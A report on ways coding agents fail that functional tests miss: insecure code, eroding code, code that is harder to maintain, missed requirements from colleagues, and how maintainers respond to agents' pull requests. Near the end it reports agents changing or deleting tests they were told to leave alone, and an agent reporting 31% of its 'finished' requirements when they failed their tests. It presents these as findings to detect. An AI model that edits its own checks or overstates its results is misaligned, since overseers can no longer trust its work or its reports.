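The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and, in most cases, no more than 100 in the final answer. It passed several weeks of internal testing. The company later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both models tested. Drops of this size are hard to detect. A tester would need about 2,900 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

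Many Anthropic employees were also using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. As with Bun's missing step, a fault can depend on the exact version. Anthropic has promised to have more employees use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the model's standing instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

Some users had already collected their own evidence. In an independent audit described by InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found a shift in how Claude worked. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to identify and fix the problems.

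## Security, upkeep and conflicting requirements: failures that functional tests do not look for

Functional tests can catch mistakes such as the compiler's faulty division or Bun's limit on long file names, if they include the right inputs. But code that returns every correct result can still let an attacker in, or be so tangled that the next change breaks it. An agent can also miss a requirement that the request left out and only a colleague knows, and tests written from that request will still pass.

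### Working code that lets attackers in

Suppose an agent writes a function that imports documents from a compressed archive. A functional test imports an ordinary archive and checks that the documents arrive. An attacker can create an archive containing a file named `../../settings.ini`, where each pair of dots means "one folder up". A careless importer writes that file outside the intended folder and may overwrite the program's settings. The person who asked for the function probably didn't think of such an archive.

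An attack like this can serve as a test. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They removed the vulnerable code and asked agents to rewrite it from a description with no mention of security. Each vulnerability yields three tasks, in which the agent rewrites the affected functions, the files that contained them, or a larger part of the repository.

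The agent's code then faces two held-out suites. The functional one has 11 tests on average. The security one has about 7, which replay attacks on the running program and check whether they succeed. The team had to rewrite many existing security tests because they only searched the source code for certain text, so a program could pass by including the right comment. The new tests had to meet these conditions:

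- On the vulnerable code, the functional tests pass and the security tests fail.
- On the developers' fixed code, both suites pass.
- When someone pastes the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments, the security tests still fail.

A program that does nothing would pass every security test, so the benchmark counts a task as solved only if the code passes both the functional and the security tests. The six agents' code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but the best agent, based on Claude Fable 5, solved only 25.1%.

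The team also ran four of the models with one extra sentence, which asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". In this table, "secure" means that the code passed every security test, and the insecure shares come from subtracting one published rate from another:

| Model | Works and secure | Works but insecure | With reminder: works and secure | With reminder: works but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
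| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 64.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 67.3% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 65.8% | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 55.6% | 19.1% | 51.3% |

One task was to rebuild a Java service that imports archives of YAML files, a text format for structured data. Kimi-K3 used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file specify which types of object the program creates. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both suites.

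Agents did best on memory safety, where the defence is usually a local check, such as whether an index is within bounds. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at those tasks were both functional and secure. The figure was 2.4% for weaknesses that let an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, and 0.7% for those that reveal information the program should withhold. Preventing these last two kinds of weakness requires a policy, such as which data a response may contain, and the task descriptions did not state one. The reminder hardly helped with either kind.

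Some of these failures resemble the hidden requirements that engineers found in SWE-bench Pro. The tests enforce the policy in the developers' fix, and an agent could not always have worked out that policy. This objection to the tests is weaker for the YAML loader or the archive, since hardly any project would want the vulnerable behaviour.

The 25.1% does not estimate how much agent-written code is secure, because every task comes from code where a developer had already made a security mistake. For most of the benchmark, the team also favoured large repositories and fixes that touched many lines. Security experts who read 20 failed attempts per model found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Some of Claude Fable 5's attempts also failed because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them.

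*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a far better result. On 48 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that was both functional and secure 86.7% of the time. It's unclear whether the different model or the different tasks explain the gap. Also asking for security in the prompt raised the joint rate only to 87.9%, because more solutions passed the security tests but fewer worked.

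A successful attack in these tests proves that the code has a weakness, but a failed one rules out only that attack. The pass rate is therefore an upper bound on security, as *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out. The same applies to BaxBench, an older benchmark of web back ends that, according to *MACGen* (2026), uses exploits written by experts.

Using several models might help, since 198 of the 450 tasks were solved by at least one of the six, while the best single model solved 113. But a user would have to know which of the six versions was secure, and for the other 252 tasks no version was secure.

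### Code that becomes harder to change

Software usually needs further changes, and poorly organised code can make them slower and riskier. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent sees a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not its earlier reasoning or the tests.

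In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. The tool first has to handle only Python, then JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the program must rewrite much of it at the second stage.

GPT 5.5 did best of the 15 models, but passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the 196 stages. Those tests include the ones from earlier stages, so an old mistake can make every later stage fail. Without the earlier tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. No agent got through all the stages of any problem.

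Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their first measure, erosion, uses cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function, which increases with each `if` or loop. They give each function a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10, where a function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and four with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 80 together. Erosion is 120/200, or 0.6.

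The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, repeating the same pair of branches for each of seven options. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 public Python repositories. Erosion also rose in 53% of those repositories. They contain different programs with different histories, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have done on the same problems.

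It is less clear whether code that does better on these measures is easier to change. Splitting the large function in the example into two, each with a complexity of 10 or less, would cut erosion from 0.6 to zero even if the new functions were just as confusing. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid common kinds of clutter, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

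### Giving the code to the next agent

A more direct way to measure upkeep is to have someone change the code and see whether the change works. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this with existing benchmark tasks:

1. They emptied the functions involved in the task and asked an agent to write them again.
2. They kept the agent's version if it passed the pass-to-pass tests but still failed the fail-to-pass tests, as the developers' old code does.
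3. An agent based on the same model then tried to resolve the original issue twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the developers'.

The comparison covered four models on four benchmarks. Agents solved fewer tasks when starting from agent-written code than from the developers' code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, more in three and the same number in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Across all the models, 454 attempts succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and in 64.3% of these it was the developers' code.

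Each attempt ran only once, so chance affects the individual figures, but it is unlikely to explain the overall imbalance. Memorization might explain part of it, because a model trained on the developers' fix can reuse it more easily on the code that fix was written for.

Standard measures of code quality, including complexity, mostly did not explain which attempts failed. The clearest signs of trouble were differences in how the agent's version checked inputs and handled errors. These are differences in behaviour that the pass-to-pass tests had missed, so some of what looks like poor maintainability may be ordinary faults that better functional tests could catch.

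*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) supports this interpretation. It tests five coding systems on 100 sequences of three changes to Python projects. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when an agent, rather than the developers, had made the earlier changes. When the earlier agent's code passed all the earlier tests and did not already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better than on the developers' code (95% interval −0.5 to 6.1). BOBA-Bench's results for longer chains of requests also support this interpretation.

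Keeping the earlier tests and running them after each change therefore seems to prevent much of the measured harm. But in all these experiments, agents did the later work. A person reading a 240-line function may struggle more than an agent, and clutter that causes little trouble over three changes could cause a lot over hundreds. Also, nobody can write a test for the next change until someone has decided what that change will be.

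### Requirements that only colleagues know

Benchmarks normally give the agent a written task, and people then argue about whether the description was complete. In a company, part of the work is finding out what the task is. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 101 assignments in 101 real repositories. The agent starts with a short handover note and joins a software organisation of 26 simulated colleagues, each with their own duties and limited knowledge. It has to collect requirements from them and from workplace records, decide what to do when the evidence conflicts, and write the code.

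Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the note averages a little over 200 words, the requirements are spread among about six colleagues, and the agent has eight hours. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, so these tasks are much larger than a typical SWE-bench task.

An assignment counts as completed only if the code passes all of its tests. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 7 assignments, and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% and completed 8. None of the other nine models completed more than one. As with BOBA-Bench's chains, the gap between tests passed and assignments completed is partly arithmetic, because one missed requirement fails the whole assignment.

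The team also gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements in writing at the start. It then passed nearly 79% of the fail-to-pass tests but still completed only 8 assignments. Missing information therefore reduces partial progress considerably, but something else prevents completion. The size of the assignments is one likely cause. Unfair tests could be another, since a single one can make an assignment impossible.

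The records of Claude Opus 5.5's runs show where requirements got lost:

- **Asking:** On average, 93% of its first questions about a work item went to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases.
- **Building:** Of the failed tests that the team could trace to a requirement, 56% concerned one that the agent knew about but had not implemented correctly.
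- **Reporting:** The agent reported 826 requirements as finished, and 255 of them (31%) failed their tests.

The first of these is the only one that tests written from the agent's own notes cannot catch. If the agent never learns of a requirement, neither the agent nor a tester who reads its notes can test for it. The private tests catch the omission because the benchmark's makers know what every colleague wanted. A company could do something similar by asking each colleague for an example of the result they expect and turning the examples into tests before the agent submits its work.

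The simulation has its own weaknesses. According to Cornelißen, GPT-5.6 Terra played all the colleagues, and GPT-6 Astra classified the agent's behaviour. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar benchmark of office work, warns that simulated colleagues may be more cooperative or patient than real ones. Real colleagues might also notice when an agent has misunderstood them and correct it without being asked.

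Results of this kind may also improve quickly. *ORGWorld* (2026) simulates whole working days in a company rather than software projects, and requires an agent to meet every responsibility and take no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 did this on 69.6% of days, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%.

### What happens to agents' changes in public projects

Studies of public repositories show how real maintainers respond to agents' work. Many of them use AIDev, which *VeeReview* (2026) describes as a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by agents in 116,211 repositories. Reported acceptance rates vary widely. One study, cited in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, and that 54.9% of the merged requests needed no further changes. Another, cited in *VeeReview*, found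 that maintainers rejected 46.41% of fixes proposed by agents.

These figures cover different agents, projects and kinds of change, so comparisons that hold some of these constant are more useful. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two. Maintainers of popular repositories accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, and they merged pull requests written with Claude Code less often than those the same developers had written without it for the same projects. However, developers may give agents different work from what they do themselves, and larger changes are less likely to be merged whichever agent writes them.

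A rejection does not necessarily mean the code was wrong. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents. Of these, 126 (35.7%) showed signs of a technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) were rejected for process reasons, such as duplicating other work or not being followed up. The remaining 117 had too little on record to tell, so the true share of technical failures could be anywhere from about 36% to 69%.

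The way GitHub labels an account can also distort comparisons. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, notes that GitHub lists a bot as having no connection to a project until the project merges one of its pull requests, then lists it as a contributor. Bots listed as contributors might have a higher acceptance rate only because they work in projects that have already accepted such changes.

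A functional test can pass whether or not a change makes a program faster. In the same study, for each fix that was supposed to improve speed, the researchers had an agent build the code before and after the change and time both versions, without knowing whether the maintainers had merged the fix. One fix was said to make a function that removes duplicate file paths two to seven times faster, so the agent timed it with 10, 200 and 1,000 paths. A maintainer could run the same comparison before deciding whether to merge a fix.

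Acceptance also does not show whether faults appear after the merge. To measure those faults, researchers would have to follow each change for months and record whether someone reversed it or traced a bug to it. Even then, people are much more likely to notice a fault in a popular library than the same fault in an abandoned project, and a maintainer may reverse a change because plans have changed. A fair comparison of agents and people would need changes of similar size from both, in the same parts of the same projects.

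### Which of these failures a test could catch

For some of the remaining failures, the correct behaviour is clear and only the test is missing. Others don't affect the result of any single run, so finding them requires a different method. The hardest to find are those where nobody has settled what counts as a failure.

| Failure | What is missing | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An archive writes files outside its folder | A test | An attack replayed on the running program |
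| The code ignores a requirement that a colleague stated | A test | An example supplied by that colleague |
| Rewritten code handles errors differently | A test | Invalid inputs run on the old and new versions |
| A "performance fix" does not make the program faster | A test | Timing both versions on inputs of several sizes |
| The same code appears in many places | Another instrument | Static analysis, which examines code without running it, or review |
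| The agent edits tests it was told to leave alone | Another instrument | A comparison of the changed files with the instructions |
| An attacker uses a method that no tester thought of | Another instrument | Monitoring of the program in use |
| Two colleagues want incompatible behaviour | An agreed standard | A decision by whoever is responsible |
| A function is "too complicated" | An agreed standard | A rule the project's maintainers accept |

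Some of these failures are easy to check for. In SWE-CoWork, 94 assignments explicitly forbade changes to existing tests, and Cornelißen reports that agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of them. A short script can detect this by listing the files an agent edited. Functional tests might miss the violation, or even pass because of it if the agent removed a test that would have failed.

Monitoring has the disadvantage of finding a failure only after the code is in use. It is still necessary for faults that depend on conditions nobody reproduces in advance, such as the dead database connections that Prisma saw when it restarted paused machines. Once someone understands such a fault, they can usually write a test for it, as Prisma did.

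Settling a disagreement over requirements can also make them testable. Suppose the support team wants error messages to include a customer's email address so that staff can find the account, but the privacy officer wants no personal data in them. An agent could satisfy either request, but code that passes a test for one would fail a test for the other, so neither test is fair until someone decides. If the company rules that messages may contain an account number but no email address, a tester can check every message against that rule.

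Other standards are harder to turn into a rule, since even the maintainers who reviewed patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected some human-written patches that their projects had already merged. *CoworkerBench* uses a language model to judge whether agents kept colleagues' confidences. Human reviewers agreed with 81.7% of the model's answers on those checks and 93.6% on the other checks.
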